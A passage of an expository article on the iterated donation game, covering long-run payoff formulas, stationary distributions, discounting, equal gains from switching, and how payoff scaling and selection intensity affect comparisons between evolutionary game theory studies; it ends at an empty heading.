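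Press and Dyson take the fourth row, whose entries come from the first three columns of M − I with one row left out each time. Multiplying these entries by any four numbers f1 to f4 and adding up gives, by the usual rule for expanding a determinant, the determinant of a 4 × 4 table with f1 to f4 in its last column. Adding the first column to the second and third does not change a determinant, and it simplifies the table to:

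| Row | First column | Second column | Third column | Fourth column |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC | p1q1 − 1 | p1 − 1 | q1 − 1 | f1 |
| CD | p2q3 | p2 − 1 | q3 | f2 |
| DC | p3q2 | p3 | q2 − 1 | f3 |
| DD | p4q4 | p4 | q4 | f4 |

Call its determinant D(f1, f2, f3, f4). The payoffs are

π1 = D(R, S, T, P) / D(1, 1, 1, 1) and π2 = D(R, T, S, P) / D(1, 1, 1, 1).

The denominator is there because a multiple of v need not add up to 1. For two win-stay lose-shift players with ε = 0.01, expanding the determinant gives

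D(f1, f2, f3, f4) = −(0.960696 f1 + 0.0099 f2 + 0.0099 f3 + 0.019504 f4).

The coefficients are the negatives of the shares found above. The denominator is −1. With b = 3 and c = 1, the numerator is about −1.941, so the payoff is again 1.94.

The formula is useful because it gives the payoff as an explicit fraction in the eight probabilities, which one can differentiate. LaPorte and colleagues do this to find the direction in which a small change to a list raises its payoff. For a single pair of numerical lists, the formula saves little work, since a computer solves the four equations immediately. The second column in the formula contains only Ann's probabilities and the third only Ben's, a separation that zero-determinant strategies rely on.

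### When the first move still matters

This calculation assumes that the transition matrix M has a single stationary distribution, which is always true when every probability in both strategies is strictly between 0 and 1. Nowak ensures this in his simulations by keeping every probability at least 0.0001 away from 0 and 1.

At the edges of the cube there can be several stationary distributions. Two tit-for-tat players who never make mistakes stay in whichever pattern they start, and each pattern has its own distribution. Mutual cooperation gives (1, 0, 0, 0), mutual defection gives (0, 0, 0, 1) and taking turns cooperating gives (0, 1/2, 1/2, 0). The determinant formula fails here because the first column of the table contains only zeros, which makes the payoff 0/0. Press and Dyson therefore call the scores of two tit-for-tat players indeterminate.

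Akin gives a general test for whether the stationary distribution is unique. A set of outcomes is closed if play can never leave it, and terminal if it also contains no smaller closed set. The distribution is unique exactly when there is one terminal set. Two exact tit-for-tat players have three terminal sets: CC alone, DD alone, and CD together with DC.

If there are several terminal sets, the long-run payoff depends on which one the game enters, and this may be random. Suppose Ann and Ben both use (1, 1/2, 1/2, 0), halfway between tit-for-tat and "repeat". After a week in which only one of them drove, each tosses a coin to decide whether to drive the next week. Eventually the coins match, and from then on both always drive or neither ever does. These two outcomes are equally likely. With b = 3 and c = 1, the long-run average payoff is 2 in the first and 0 in the second, so the expected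 payoff is 1.

LaPorte, Wang and colleagues (2025) list every strategy that has this problem against itself in the supplement to *Evolutionary processes that resolve cooperative dilemmas*. Only three things matter about each entry: whether it is 0, 1 or something in between. That leaves 3 to the power 4, or 81, types of list to check by hand. Five families fail to have a unique stationary distribution:

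| List | Patterns that can continue for ever | Members |
|---|---|---|
| (1, p2, p3, 0) | CC; or DD | Tit-for-tat, grim, repeat |
| (p1, 1, 0, p4) | CD; or DC | Repeat |
| (1, 0, 1, p4) | CC; or CD and DC in turn | Tit-for-tat, Firm But Fair |
| (p1, 0, 1, 0) | DD; or CD and DC in turn | Tit-for-tat |
| (0, 0, 1, 1) | CC and DD in turn; or CD and DC in turn | This list only |

The first two families are squares in the four-dimensional cube, the next two are lines and the last is a point. A list chosen at random has zero probability of falling in any of them. But lists that people choose for their simplicity often do, since the five families contain 10 of the cube's 16 corners. The other six include always cooperate, always defect and win-stay lose-shift.

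A strategy outside the five families can still have an ambiguous payoff against a different strategy. Suppose Ann plays win-stay lose-shift without errors and Ben always cooperates. Ann keeps cooperating if her first move is C and keeps defecting if it is D. With b = 3 and c = 1, she averages 2 in the first case and 3 in the second, even though both strategies have a unique payoff against themselves. If one player's four probabilities all lie strictly between 0 and 1, the payoff depends on the first move only when the other player uses "repeat", which means never changing moves.

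The timing of moves also affects whether a first move must be specified. In *Cooperation in alternating interactions with memory constraints*, Park, Nowak and Hilbe (2022) study players who move one after the other, each seeing the other's latest move. They specify a cooperative first move for tit-for-tat and grim so that payoffs are well defined, but they don't need to specify one for the deterministic form of Firm But Fair, (1, 0, 1, 1). Two such players return to cooperation from any start when moves alternate. When they move at the same time, they can take turns defecting forever, as the third family shows.

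Adding small errors always produces a single payoff, but its value depends on the kind of error. The following three lists all approach tit-for-tat as ε shrinks, yet their payoffs differ. Two players who use (1, ε, 1, ε) occasionally forgive and never defect after mutual cooperation, so they eventually cooperate for ever and average 2. Two who use (1 − ε, 0, 1 − ε, 0) sometimes defect by mistake and never forgive, so they end at DD and average 0. With errors in both directions, (1 − ε, ε, 1 − ε, ε), they average 1. These values hold however small ε is. A payoff for tit-for-tat against itself therefore means little unless either the first moves or the type of error is specified.

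### Games that may end

Suppose that the game continues after each round with probability δ, and that Ann and Ben cooperate in the first round with probabilities p0 and q0. The outcomes of that round then have probabilities

v(0) = (p0q0, p0(1 − q0), (1 − p0)q0, (1 − p0)(1 − q0)).

After t further rounds the probabilities are v(0)M^t, and the game lasts that long with probability δ^t. Adding up the expected payoffs of all rounds and dividing by the expected length, 1/(1 − δ), gives the payoff per round. Ichinose and Masuda (2017), in *Zero-determinant strategies in finitely repeated games*, who write w for δ, sum the series:

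π1 = (1 − δ) v(0) (I − δM)^−1 (R, S, T, P),

with the four payoffs written as a column. The inverse matrix plays the part that 1/(1 − x) plays in the sum 1 + x + x² + … of ordinary numbers. For player 2, (R, T, S, P) takes the place of (R, S, T, P).

This formula never produces 0/0. The part that multiplies the payoffs is again a row of four shares, u = (1 − δ)v(0)(I − δM)^−1, and it satisfies

u = (1 − δ)v(0) + δuM.

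The equation describes play that starts afresh with probability 1 − δ after every round. No pattern of moves can continue forever without a restart, and for any δ below 1 the equation has exactly one solution. That solution depends on the first moves, but each player's strategy now includes a first move, so any two complete strategies give each player a single payoff. As δ approaches 1, the payoff approaches the long-run average for the same first moves.

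Ann and Ben again both play exact tit-for-tat, with b = 3 and c = 1. Ann starts with C and Ben with D, so Ann's payoffs run −1, 3, −1, 3 and so on, and Ben's run 3, −1, 3, −1. Per round, Ann earns (3δ − 1)/(1 + δ) and Ben earns (3 − δ)/(1 + δ). At δ = 0.9, that is about 0.89 for Ann and 1.11 for Ben. In the endless game both earn 1, so the payoffs don't show Ben's advantage from defecting first.

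Discounting also changes how much harm mistakes do. A noisy tit-for-tat player with ε = 0.01 cooperates with probability 0.99 after a C and 0.01 after a D, so if both players cooperated in the first round, the gap between their cooperation probability and 1/2 shrinks by a factor of 0.98 each round. Their average cooperation rate over the game is then 1/2 + (1 − δ)/(2(1 − 0.98δ)). Two win-stay lose-shift players reach their long-run shares by the third round. The rates compare as follows:

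| δ | Expected rounds | Tit-for-tat | Win-stay lose-shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.924 | 0.975 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.668 | 0.971 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 0.524 | 0.971 |
| Endless game | – | 0.500 | 0.971 |

In a game of about ten rounds, most pairs of tit-for-tat players finish before either makes a mistake, so tit-for-tat does nearly as well as win-stay lose-shift. The long-run payoff of 1/2 is a good approximation only when the game lasts much longer than the 50 or so rounds between mistakes.

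## What is special about donation payoffs?

The methods for calculating long-run payoffs work for any R, S, T and P, but they need the long-run shares of all four outcomes. In the donation game, it is enough to know how often Ann cooperates and how often Ben does, because Ann's trip costs her c and gives Ben b whether or not Ben also drives that week.

### Equal gains from switching

Suppose Ann switches from cooperating to defecting for one round. If Ben cooperates, her payoff rises from R to T. If he defects, it rises from S to P. A game has equal gains from switching if the two increases are the same, T − R = P − S, or equivalently

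R + P = S + T.

In the donation game both sums are b − c, and both increases are c.

The payoffs from Axelrod's tournaments, T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, do not have this property, because R + P = 4 and S + T = 5. A player gains 2 by defecting against a cooperator but only 1 by defecting against a defector. Chen, Wang and Fu (2022) call these the conventional payoffs in *The Geometry of Zero-Determinant Strategies*.

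Lowering T from 5 to 4 makes the gains equal. Each payoff is then 1 more than in the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1. Subtracting P from every payoff turns any prisoner's dilemma with equal gains from switching into a donation game with b = T − P and c = P − S.

The idea extends to games with more than two moves. Lesigang, Hilbe and Glynatsi (2026), in *Characterisation of reactive Nash equilibria in repeated additive games*, call a game additive if each payoff is the sum of a part that depends only on the player's own move and a part that depends only on the other player's. One of their examples is the donation game with an added moderate form of cooperation that has a smaller cost and benefit.

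### Payoffs from cooperation rates

Ann's cooperation rate is γ1 = v_CC + v_CD, and Ben's is γ2 = v_CC + v_DC, where the four shares come from the stationary distribution. Putting the donation payoffs into the formula for Ann's long-run payoff gives

π1 = (b − c)v_CC − c v_CD + b v_DC

= b(v_CC + v_DC) − c(v_CC + v_CD)

= bγ2 − cγ1.

Ann receives b whenever Ben cooperates and pays c whenever she does. By the same argument, π2 = bγ1 − cγ2.

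As LaPorte and colleagues point out, the timing of cooperation therefore makes no difference. Suppose that Ann and Ben each drive in half of all weeks. The table gives the average payoff to each of them for three ways of doing this:

| Pattern | v_CC | Donation game, b = 3 and c = 1 | Tournament payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| They take turns | 0 | 1 | 2.5 |
| Each tosses a coin every week | 1/4 | 1 | 2.25 |
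| Both drive one week and neither the next | 1/2 | 1 | 2 |

The last column varies because payoffs in a general game also depend on how often the two players cooperate in the same round. Writing the other three shares in terms of γ1, γ2 and v_CC gives

π1 = P + (T − P)γ2 − (P − S)γ1 + (R + P − S − T)v_CC.

Donation payoffs have equal gains from switching, so the last term is zero. With the tournament payoffs, the formula becomes π1 = 1 + 4γ2 − γ1 − v_CC, so for given cooperation rates, players earn more if they cooperate in different rounds.

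This also explains why two strategies that Nowak compared, (1/2, 0, 1, 1/2) and (1/2, 1, 0, 1/2), earn the same against a random opponent when b = 3 and c = 1. With either strategy, the player and the opponent each cooperate half the time on average, so the payoff is (b − c)/2 = 1. Nowak proves that in any game the second strategy's advantage over the first is about 0.04 times S + T − R − P. This advantage is zero in every donation game and about 0.12 when T rises from 3 to 6.

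The formula π1 = bγ2 − cγ1 does not require memory-one strategies. Lesigang and colleagues derive its general form for any two strategies that produce long-run frequencies of moves. It also holds for games that may end, as long as the cooperation rates weight each round as the payoffs do. Timing then matters again, because early cooperation gets more weight. For example, if two tit-for-tat players take turns cooperating and Ann goes first, her weighted rate at δ = 0.9 is 0.526 and Ben's is 0.474. These rates give the payoffs of 0.89 and 1.11 found earlier.

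A result proved for the donation game may hold for other prisoner's dilemmas. Glynatsi and colleagues focus on the donation game for simplicity and say that most of their findings are easy to extend. But a proof that uses only cooperation rates needs a new argument when the gains from switching are unequal. Some results fail, including a time-reversal symmetry that LaPorte and colleagues found in models of evolving populations.

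### The sum and the difference

Adding the two payoffs, and subtracting one from the other, gives two identities that Nowak uses:

π1 + π2 = (b − c)(γ1 + γ2),

π1 − π2 = (b + c)(γ2 − γ1).

The first shows that every act of cooperation adds b − c to the pair's total payoff, regardless of who cooperates or when. The second shows that the player who cooperates less earns more. If Ann drives in 60% of weeks and Ben in 80%, then with b = 3 and c = 1 Ann averages 1.8 and Ben averages 1. Their total is 2 × 1.4 = 2.8, and Ann is ahead by 4 × 0.2 = 0.8.

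A player can earn more than the other without earning much. If Ann never drives and Ben drives in 20% of weeks, Ann is again ahead by 0.8, but she averages only 0.6. If both drove in 80% of weeks, neither would be ahead and each would average 1.6. Driving less raises Ann's average only if Ben does not cut back too much in response.

By the first identity, the average payoff per round in a population equals b − c times the average cooperation rate. Nowak can therefore read cooperation rates from average payoffs. For example, if b − c = 2, an average payoff of 1.5 means that players cooperate 75% of the time.

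Only the first identity depends on equal gains from switching. Since γ2 − γ1 = v_DC − v_CD, the second is Akin's formula for the payoff difference, with T − S = b + c in the donation game, so the player who cooperates less earns more in every prisoner's dilemma. In general, the total depends on more than how often each player cooperates. With the tournament payoffs it is 2 + 3(γ1 + γ2) − 2v_CC, so calculating it also requires v_CC, the frequency of mutual cooperation.

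As the cost rises towards the benefit, an extra act of cooperation adds less to the total payoff but shifts the payoff difference more. With b = 1 and c = 0.99, it adds only 0.01 to the total but shifts the difference by 1.99 in the other player's favour.

### The payoff parallelogram

Imagine a graph with Ann's long-run payoff on the horizontal axis and Ben's on the vertical axis. All the possible pairs of payoffs form a parallelogram. Its corners are the results of repeating one outcome for ever:

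| Outcome | Corner | With b = 3 and c = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Both drive | (b − c, b − c) | (2, 2) |
| Only Ann drives | (−c, b) | (−1, 3) |
| Neither drives | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Only Ben drives | (b, −c) | (3, −1) |

Raising Ann's cooperation rate from 0 to 1 moves the point from (0, 0) along an edge to (−1, 3). Raising Ben's instead moves it along another edge to (3, −1), and raising both moves it to (2, 2). The four edges have the same length, so the parallelogram is a rhombus.

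On the diagonal from (0, 0) to (2, 2), the players cooperate equally often and earn the same. On the diagonal from (−1, 3) to (3, −1), their cooperation rates add up to 1 and their payoffs add up to 2. The diagonals cross at (1, 1).

Two players who ignore the past and cooperate with fixed probabilities can reach any point in the parallelogram. Each point corresponds to exactly one pair of cooperation rates, which the payoffs determine:

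γ1 = (cπ1 + bπ2)/(b² − c²) and γ2 = (bπ1 + cπ2)/(b² − c²).

Payoffs of 1.8 and 1, for example, give back the rates of 0.6 and 0.8.

Either player can avoid a negative payoff by always defecting. The folk theorem's equilibria therefore lie where neither payoff is negative. In the example, this region has corners at (0, 0), (8/3, 0), (2, 2) and (0, 8/3). At (8/3, 0), Ben drives every week and Ann drives one week in three, so Ann gets the whole gain.

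With the tournament payoffs, the corners are (3, 3), (0, 5), (1, 1) and (5, 0), which form a kite. Payoffs no longer determine cooperation rates. Both players average 2.5 if they take turns cooperating, so that each cooperates half the time, but they also average 2.5 if both cooperate in three rounds out of four and both defect in the fourth.

Chen and colleagues note that the four payoff points form a non-convex polygon if S + T is less than 2P. With T = 4, R = 3, P = 2 and S = −1, the point for mutual defection, (2, 2), lies inside the triangle formed by the other three, and taking turns cooperating earns each player an average of 1.5. This can't happen in the donation game, because S + T = b − c is positive and P is 0.

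### Two reactive players

If both players use reactive strategies, their cooperation rates follow from two linear equations, without the 4 × 4 transition matrix. A reactive Ann cooperates with probability p1 after Ben cooperates and p2 after he defects. In the long run Ben cooperates in a share γ2 of rounds, so Ann's rate is p1γ2 + p2(1 − γ2). Let r = p1 − p2 and r′ = q1 − q2. These numbers measure how strongly Ann and Ben respond to each other's moves. The equations are

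γ1 = p2 + rγ2 and γ2 = q2 + r′γ1.

Their solution is

γ1 = (p2 + rq2)/(1 − rr′) and γ2 = (q2 + r′p2)/(1 − rr′).

Suppose Ann always cooperates after Ben does and forgives a defection with probability 0.2. Ben cooperates with probability 0.5 after she cooperates and 0.25 after she defects. Then r = 0.8 and r′ = 0.25, and the equations become

γ1 = 0.2 + 0.8γ2 and γ2 = 0.25 + 0.25γ1.

The solution is γ1 = 0.5 and γ2 = 0.375. With b = 3 and c = 1, Ann averages 3 × 0.375 − 0.5 = 0.625 and Ben averages 3 × 0.5 − 0.375 = 1.125.

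Balabanova, Duong and Hilbe (2024), in *Adaptive dynamics of direct reciprocity with N rounds of memory*, combine these steps into a single formula:

π1 = [b(q2 + r′p2) − c(p2 + rq2)]/(1 − rr′).

Their final formula is correct, but their separate definition of Ben's cooperation rate has r where it should have r′.

If both players use the same reactive strategy, the cooperation rate is p2/(1 − p1 + p2). LaPorte and Nowak (2023), in *A geometric process of evolutionary game dynamics*, call this the strategy's cooperativity. Tit-for-tat with a 1% error rate has a cooperativity of 0.01/0.02 = 1/2, the value found earlier from the full matrix. Generous tit-for-tat with x = 2/3 and the same error rate has a cooperativity of about 0.985, slightly above win-stay lose-shift's 0.971.

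The denominator 1 − rr′ is zero only if both players use exact tit-for-tat or both use its reverse. In those cases, the rates depend on the first moves.

The equations for the cooperation rates are valid in any game with two moves, because the strategies do not depend on payoffs. In a game without equal gains, calculating the average payoffs also requires v_CC. Ann responds only to Ben's last move and Ben only to Ann's, so unless 1 − rr′ = 0, their current moves are uncorrelated in the long run and v_CC = γ1γ2. In the example, v_CC is 0.1875, and Ann would average 1.8125 with the tournament payoffs.

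The equation for Ann's rate also holds when only Ann is reactive, however much Ben remembers. In the donation game Ben's payoff is then

π2 = bγ1 − cγ2 = bp2 + (br − c)γ2.

Against a reactive player, Ben's payoff depends only on how often he cooperates, so he can replace any strategy with one that ignores the past and cooperates equally often, and still earn the same. Lesigang and colleagues prove this for additive games in general. In the example, π2 = 0.6 + 1.4γ2, so Ben's payoff is highest, at 2, if he always cooperates and lowest, at 0.6, if he always defects.

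As Ben's rate rises from 0 to 1, the pair of payoffs moves along a straight line in the parallelogram, from (−0.2, 0.6) to (2, 2). Every reactive strategy in the donation game is therefore a zero-determinant strategy. Chen and colleagues show that this requires equal gains from switching, and it follows from their algebra that tit-for-tat is the only exception to this requirement.

### Taking turns

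Taking turns earns Ann and Ben only half as much as mutual cooperation because they make one trip a week between them instead of two. Ann's trip is worth no more to the pair in a week when Ben stays at home, so they gain nothing by driving in different weeks.

In other games the cooperator's loss in a mixed round can be small compared with the defector's gain. The effect of raising T while keeping R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0 is:

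| T | Gain from defecting against a cooperator | Gain from defecting against a defector | Average from taking turns | Average from mutual cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 5 | 2 | 1 | 2.5 | 3 |
| 6 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 7 | 4 | 1 | 3.5 | 3 |

Only the first row has equal gains from switching, so alternating there earns halfway between mutual defection and mutual cooperation. Unequal gains do not by themselves make alternating best, since mutual cooperation is still better at T = 5. Alternating is best only when S + T is greater than 2R, as in the last row.

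LaPorte and colleagues call alternation ST-reciprocity, since each player receives S and T in turn. They note that memory-one strategies of the form (p1, 0, 1, p4), with p1 and p4 small but positive, can achieve it. Two such players usually both defect after CC or DD, but eventually only one of them cooperates. From then on, each switches moves every round, because p2 = 0 and p3 = 1. With T = 7, they average 3.5 each, which is more than two unconditional cooperators each earn.

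## What does setting b − c = 1 change, and what does it leave alone?

The payoffs of a donation game contain two numbers, b and c, but only their ratio affects the players' incentives. If Ann and Ben measure the cost and benefit of a trip in minutes instead of hours, both numbers become 60 times larger, but each parent has the same reasons to drive or stay at home. Choosing the unit so that b − c = 1 therefore leaves a single parameter without affecting best replies or equilibria. It can change the results in models of evolving populations, because those models contain another number that depends on the unit.

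### The gain from mutual cooperation as the unit

Mutual cooperation earns each player b − c more per round than mutual defection. Dividing all four payoffs by this gain gives

R = 1, S = −k, T = 1 + k, P = 0, where k = c/(b − c).

The normalised cost is k, and the normalised benefit is 1 + k because b = (b − c) + c. In the running example the gain is 2, so the benefit of 3 becomes 1.5 and the cost of 1 becomes k = 0.5. The payoffs 2, −1, 3 and 0 become 1, −0.5, 1.5 and 0. The ordering T > R > P > S becomes 1 + k > 1 > 0 > −k, which holds for every positive k, and the condition 2R > T + S becomes 2 > 1.

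Putting the new benefit and cost into the formula for Ann's long-run payoff gives

π1 = (1 + k)γ2 − kγ1 = γ2 + k(γ2 − γ1).

Ann's payoff is Ben's cooperation rate plus k times the amount by which his rate exceeds hers. If she drives in 60% of weeks and he drives in 80%, she averages 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.9 and he averages 0.6 − 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5. These are half the earlier payoffs of 1.8 and 1.

In a uniform population, where everyone uses the same strategy, two players cooperate equally often in the long run if that strategy has a unique stationary distribution against itself. The term with k is then zero, so π = γ. With an error rate of 1%, two win-stay lose-shift players each earn 0.971 and two tit-for-tat players each earn 0.5, whatever the cost of cooperating.

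In a mixed population the average payoff still equals the average cooperation rate, by the earlier identity for the sum of two payoffs, but individual payoffs can be far from the average. When an unconditional cooperator meets an unconditional defector at k = 99, the cooperator earns −99 and the defector earns 100. Their average payoff is 0.5, equal to their average cooperation rate.

One trip costs as much as a player gains from k rounds of mutual cooperation. The earlier condition for cooperation to be worthwhile against tit-for-tat was that δ is at least c/b. In a game that may end after any round, this means the expected length must be at least 1 + k rounds, which is 1.5 rounds in the running example and 100 rounds when k = 99.

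### Three scales

Researchers also commonly measure payoffs in units of the benefit, so that b = 1, or in units of the cost, so that c = 1.

| Scale | R, S, T, P | Free parameter | Range | In terms of k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| b = 1 | 1 − c, −c, 1, 0 | c, equal to c/b | 0 to 1 | k/(1 + k) |
| c = 1 | b − 1, −1, b, 0 | b, equal to b/c | Above 1 | 1 + 1/k |
| b − c = 1 | 1, −k, 1 + k, 0 | k | Above 0 | k |

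These are the values for five games:

| c/b | b/c | k |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 1/9 |
| 1/3 | 3 | 0.5 |
| 1/2 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 1.053 | 19 |
| 0.99 | 1.010 | 99 |

LaPorte and colleagues use the first of these games for their figures, and the second is the running example. At k = 1, the extra gain from defecting against a cooperator equals the gain from mutual cooperation. The last two games come from Nowak's simulations of very costly cooperation.

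Iyer and Killingback use the first scale, dividing every payoff by b. Murase, Hilbe and Baek (2022) set c = 1 in *Evolution of direct reciprocity in group-structured populations*, a study of memory-one players who mostly imitate members of their own group. Nowak uses the first scale for his most costly donation games and the third for his comparison of different kinds of game. He sets R = 1 and P = 0, which is equivalent to b − c = 1 in a donation game, though he does not write it that way.

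Papers use the letter r for different ratios, so it does not show which payoff scale they use. It stands for c/b in *The survival of the weakest in a biased donation game* (2026), for b/c in *Inferring to C or not to C* (2023) and for c/(b − c) in *Exploration enhances cooperation in the multi-agent communication system* (2026), which calls it the dilemma strength. In the running example, r is 1/3, 3 or 0.5, respectively.

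*The survival of the weakest in a biased donation game* prefers c/b to b/c because c/b is monotone and bounded. The first reason is weak, since b/c is also monotone, in the opposite direction. The second is convenient because it lets all donation games fit on an axis from 0 to 1. However, games with c/b = 0.95 and c/b = 0.99 lie close together on that axis, although c is 19 times the payoff from a round of mutual cooperation in the first and 99 times in the second. The parameter k separates these games but has no upper limit.

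### Donation games among other games

Nowak's normalised games extend the third scale to other games with two moves. He keeps R = 1 and P = 0, and writes S = u and T = 1 + v. A lone cooperator earns u, and v is the extra gain from defecting against a cooperator. Each pair (u, v) is a point on a plane, and the two signs determine the kind of game:

| Game | u | v | Best move in a single round |
|---|---|---|---|
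| Prisoner's dilemma | Negative | Positive | Defect |
| Snowdrift | Positive | Positive | The opposite of the other player's move |
| Stag hunt | Negative | Negative | The same as the other player's move |
| Harmony | Positive | Negative | Cooperate |

A donation game has u = −k and v = k, so the donation games form the half of the line u + v = 0 on which v is positive. This half-line starts at the origin, where c = 0, and divides the prisoner's dilemma quadrant in two. Games with larger k lie further from the origin, and the running example is at (−0.5, 0.5). The condition for equal gains from switching, R + P = S + T, becomes u + v = 0 in this notation.

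Any game in which R is greater than P has a place on the plane. Subtracting P from every payoff and dividing by R − P gives

u = (S − P)/(R − P) and v = (T − R)/(R − P).

Axelrod's tournament payoffs are at (−0.5, 1), above the donation line. Lowering T from 5 to 4 moves them to (−0.5, 0.5), the same point as the running example. Raising T to 6 instead puts them on the line u + v = 1, where taking turns earns the same as cooperating every time. Above that line, taking turns earns more.

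A general prisoner's dilemma thus keeps two parameters after the normalisation, and results for donation games cover only one line through its quadrant. *Relationships between dilemma strength and fixation properties in coevolutionary games* (2019) also describes games by two numbers called u and v, but its u is a "gamble-intending" dilemma strength and its v a "risk-averting" one, so a point copied from one paper to the other would represent the wrong game.

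The choice of scale also affects which games a study samples. Nowak's main simulations cover 289 games, with u and v running from −8 to 8 in steps of 1. The donation games among them have whole-number values of k from 1 to 8, so c/b runs from 0.5 to 0.89. *Mutation enhances cooperation in direct reciprocity* (Tkadlec, Hilbe and Nowak, 2023) instead varies c/b from 0.05 to 0.95 in steps of 0.1 in its simulations of strategies that remember two rounds. Half of its ten games have k below 1 and are easier than every donation game on Nowak's grid. The share of games in which cooperation evolves would therefore not be directly comparable between the two studies.

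### What a change of unit cannot alter

Suppose that every payoff x in the table for a single round becomes ax + d, where a is positive. Dividing by b − c is the case a = 1/(b − c) and d = 0. The players' lists determine the long-run shares of the four outcomes without using the payoffs, and the shares add up to 1. A player's long-run payoff therefore becomes

v · (aR + d, aS + d, aT + d, aP + d) = aπ + d.

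The same holds for the payoff per round in games that may end, because the weights there also add up to 1. Three results follow from this equation.

Best replies stay the same. If one strategy earns at least as much as another against Ben, it still does after we multiply both payoffs by the same positive number and add the same constant. Nash equilibria are pairs of best replies, so they stay the same too. We can therefore write every equilibrium condition in the donation game with k as the only payoff parameter. For example, the limit on generous tit-for-tat's forgiveness, 1 − c/b, becomes 1/(1 + k), which is still 2/3 in the running example.

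The slope that a zero-determinant strategy enforces is also unaffected. *Autocratic strategies for iterated games with arbitrary action spaces* (2015) writes the enforced relation with κ for the baseline, which is ℓ here: π1 − ℓ = χ(π2 − ℓ). After the change of unit, the two payoffs satisfy the same equation with the same χ, but with aℓ + d in place of ℓ. Suppose Ann uses the reactive strategy (1, 0.2, 1, 0.2). With b = 3 and c = 1, she enforces

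π1 − 2 = (11/7)(π2 − 2),

and with b = 1.5 and c = 0.5 she enforces

π1 − 1 = (11/7)(π2 − 1).

Changing k is a different matter, because it changes the game. At k = 1, the same four probabilities enforce a slope of 2.

The third result concerns models in which a population changes its strategy in the direction that raises payoffs fastest, such as adaptive dynamics, which LaPorte and colleagues study. In adaptive dynamics, the population consists of nearly identical strategies, and each of the four probabilities changes at a rate equal to the derivative of a mutant's payoff with respect to that probability. The constant d disappears from the derivative and a multiplies all four rates, so the population follows the same path through the cube of strategies, but a times as fast. In the running example, the normalisation halves the payoffs, so the population takes twice as long to follow the path.

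LaPorte and colleagues use similar reasoning, with a = −1, to explain the time-reversal symmetry of donation games. Multiplying all payoffs by −1 makes the population follow its paths backwards. Adding R + P to each payoff then does not change the paths. Since R + P = S + T, the payoffs after CC, CD, DC and DD are now P, T, S and R, and exchanging the names of C and D restores the original game. Every path therefore has a counterpart that runs in the opposite direction, with (1 − p4, 1 − p3, 1 − p2, 1 − p1) in place of (p1, p2, p3, p4).

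Iyer and Killingback make the point about speed for the replicator equation, in which strategies that earn more than the population's average become more common. If a share x of a large population cooperates in a one-round donation game and the rest defect, the equation is

dx/dt = −cx(1 − x).

The cost c in this equation is c/b when b = 1, 1 when c = 1 and k when b − c = 1. At c/b = 1/3, the share of cooperators falls from 90% to 10% in 13.2 units of time with b = 1, 4.4 with c = 1 and 8.8 with b − c = 1. The curve is the same in all three cases apart from the labels on the time axis.

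Those labels matter for comparing different games. As the cost approaches the benefit, the speed of decline approaches 1 on the first scale, stays at 1 on the second and grows without limit on the third. Whether defection spreads faster in games with higher costs therefore depends on the unit.

### The strength of selection

Most simulations of evolving populations include chance. In a rule used by both Nowak and Tkadlec and colleagues, a player with payoff π_F picks a random role model with payoff π_R and copies the role model's strategy with probability

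1/(1 + exp[−β(π_R − π_F)]).

The selection intensity β determines how strongly payoffs affect copying. At β = 0 the probability of copying is always 1/2, and at very high β players almost always copy someone who earns more and almost never copy someone who earns less. Nowak adds up payoffs over several games and divides the difference by the average number of games, but this does not affect the conversion between scales.

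Payoffs enter the rule only through the product of β and a payoff difference. Dividing all payoffs by b − c divides their differences by b − c, so β must be multiplied by b − c to keep the copying probabilities unchanged. In the running example, β = 10 becomes 20.

A donation game with b = 1, c = 0.99 and β = 100 is therefore the same model as one with k = 99 and an intensity of 1. In the original units, mutual cooperators earn 0.01 more than mutual defectors. Multiplying this difference by β gives 1, so a mutual defector copies a mutual cooperator with probability 0.73. A player who exploits a cooperator earns 0.99 more than a mutual cooperator. Multiplying by β gives 99, which makes copying the exploiter practically certain. As Nowak notes, β multiplies both the temptation to defect and the gain from cooperation, so it cannot change the ratio of the first to the second, which is k here.

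On its own, "β = 10" is an incomplete description of a model, much as "a speed of 10" is without a unit. The following table converts it to the normalised scale:

| c/b | k | β = 10 with b = 1 | β = 10 with c = 1 | β = 10 with b − c = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1/9 | 9 | 90 | 10 |
| 1/3 | 0.5 | 6.7 | 20 | 10 |
| 1/2 | 1 | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.95 | 19 | 0.5 | 0.53 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 99 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 10 |

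Varying the cost at a fixed β is a different experiment on each scale. Tkadlec and colleagues plot the average cooperation rate against c/b and expect it to fall, because a higher cost makes cooperation less rewarding. They set b = 1 and β = 10, so the normalised intensity also falls along the curve, from nearly 10 when c/b is near 0 to nearly 0 when c/b is near 1. On the normalised scale, a drop in cooperation combines the effect of a higher c/b with the effect of weaker selection on the gain from cooperating.

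Both choices are reasonable. If the benefit of a trip stays the same while fuel becomes more expensive, it makes sense to fix b and β and vary c. If trips always cost the same but differ in how useful they are, c = 1 is the natural choice. Murase and colleagues also set c = 1, so raising b from 2 to 6 at a fixed intensity makes selection on the gain from cooperation five times as strong. Fixing β and setting b − c = 1 makes it possible to vary k while keeping the influence of that gain on copying constant.

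Comparing results between papers requires converting the cost. When Nowak compares his results with those of Tkadlec and colleagues for strategies that remember two rounds, he gives the highest cost they studied as 20/21, or k = 20. It was actually 0.95, or k = 19. The value 20/21 comes from Nowak's own wider grid, on which k rises in steps of 5.

The small error in the cost matters less than the difference in selection intensity. Both papers use β = 10, but Tkadlec and colleagues measure payoffs in units of b, while Nowak's grid uses units of b − c, so the normalised intensities are 0.5 and 10 respectively. For populations of 100, Tkadlec and colleagues found hardly any cooperation at the highest costs, and Nowak found a median cooperation rate of 0.54 at k = 20. Nowak describes these findings as in agreement, although selection is 20 times stronger in Nowak's model.

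Even the direction of an effect can depend on the scale. With b = 1, Nowak finds that the range of β in which cooperation thrives moves up when c rises from 0.95 to 0.99. The gain from cooperation, b − c, falls by a factor of five, from 0.05 to 0.01. If we rescale both games to b − c = 1, the range therefore moves down, unless it moved up by at least a factor of five on the original scale.

### Adding a constant

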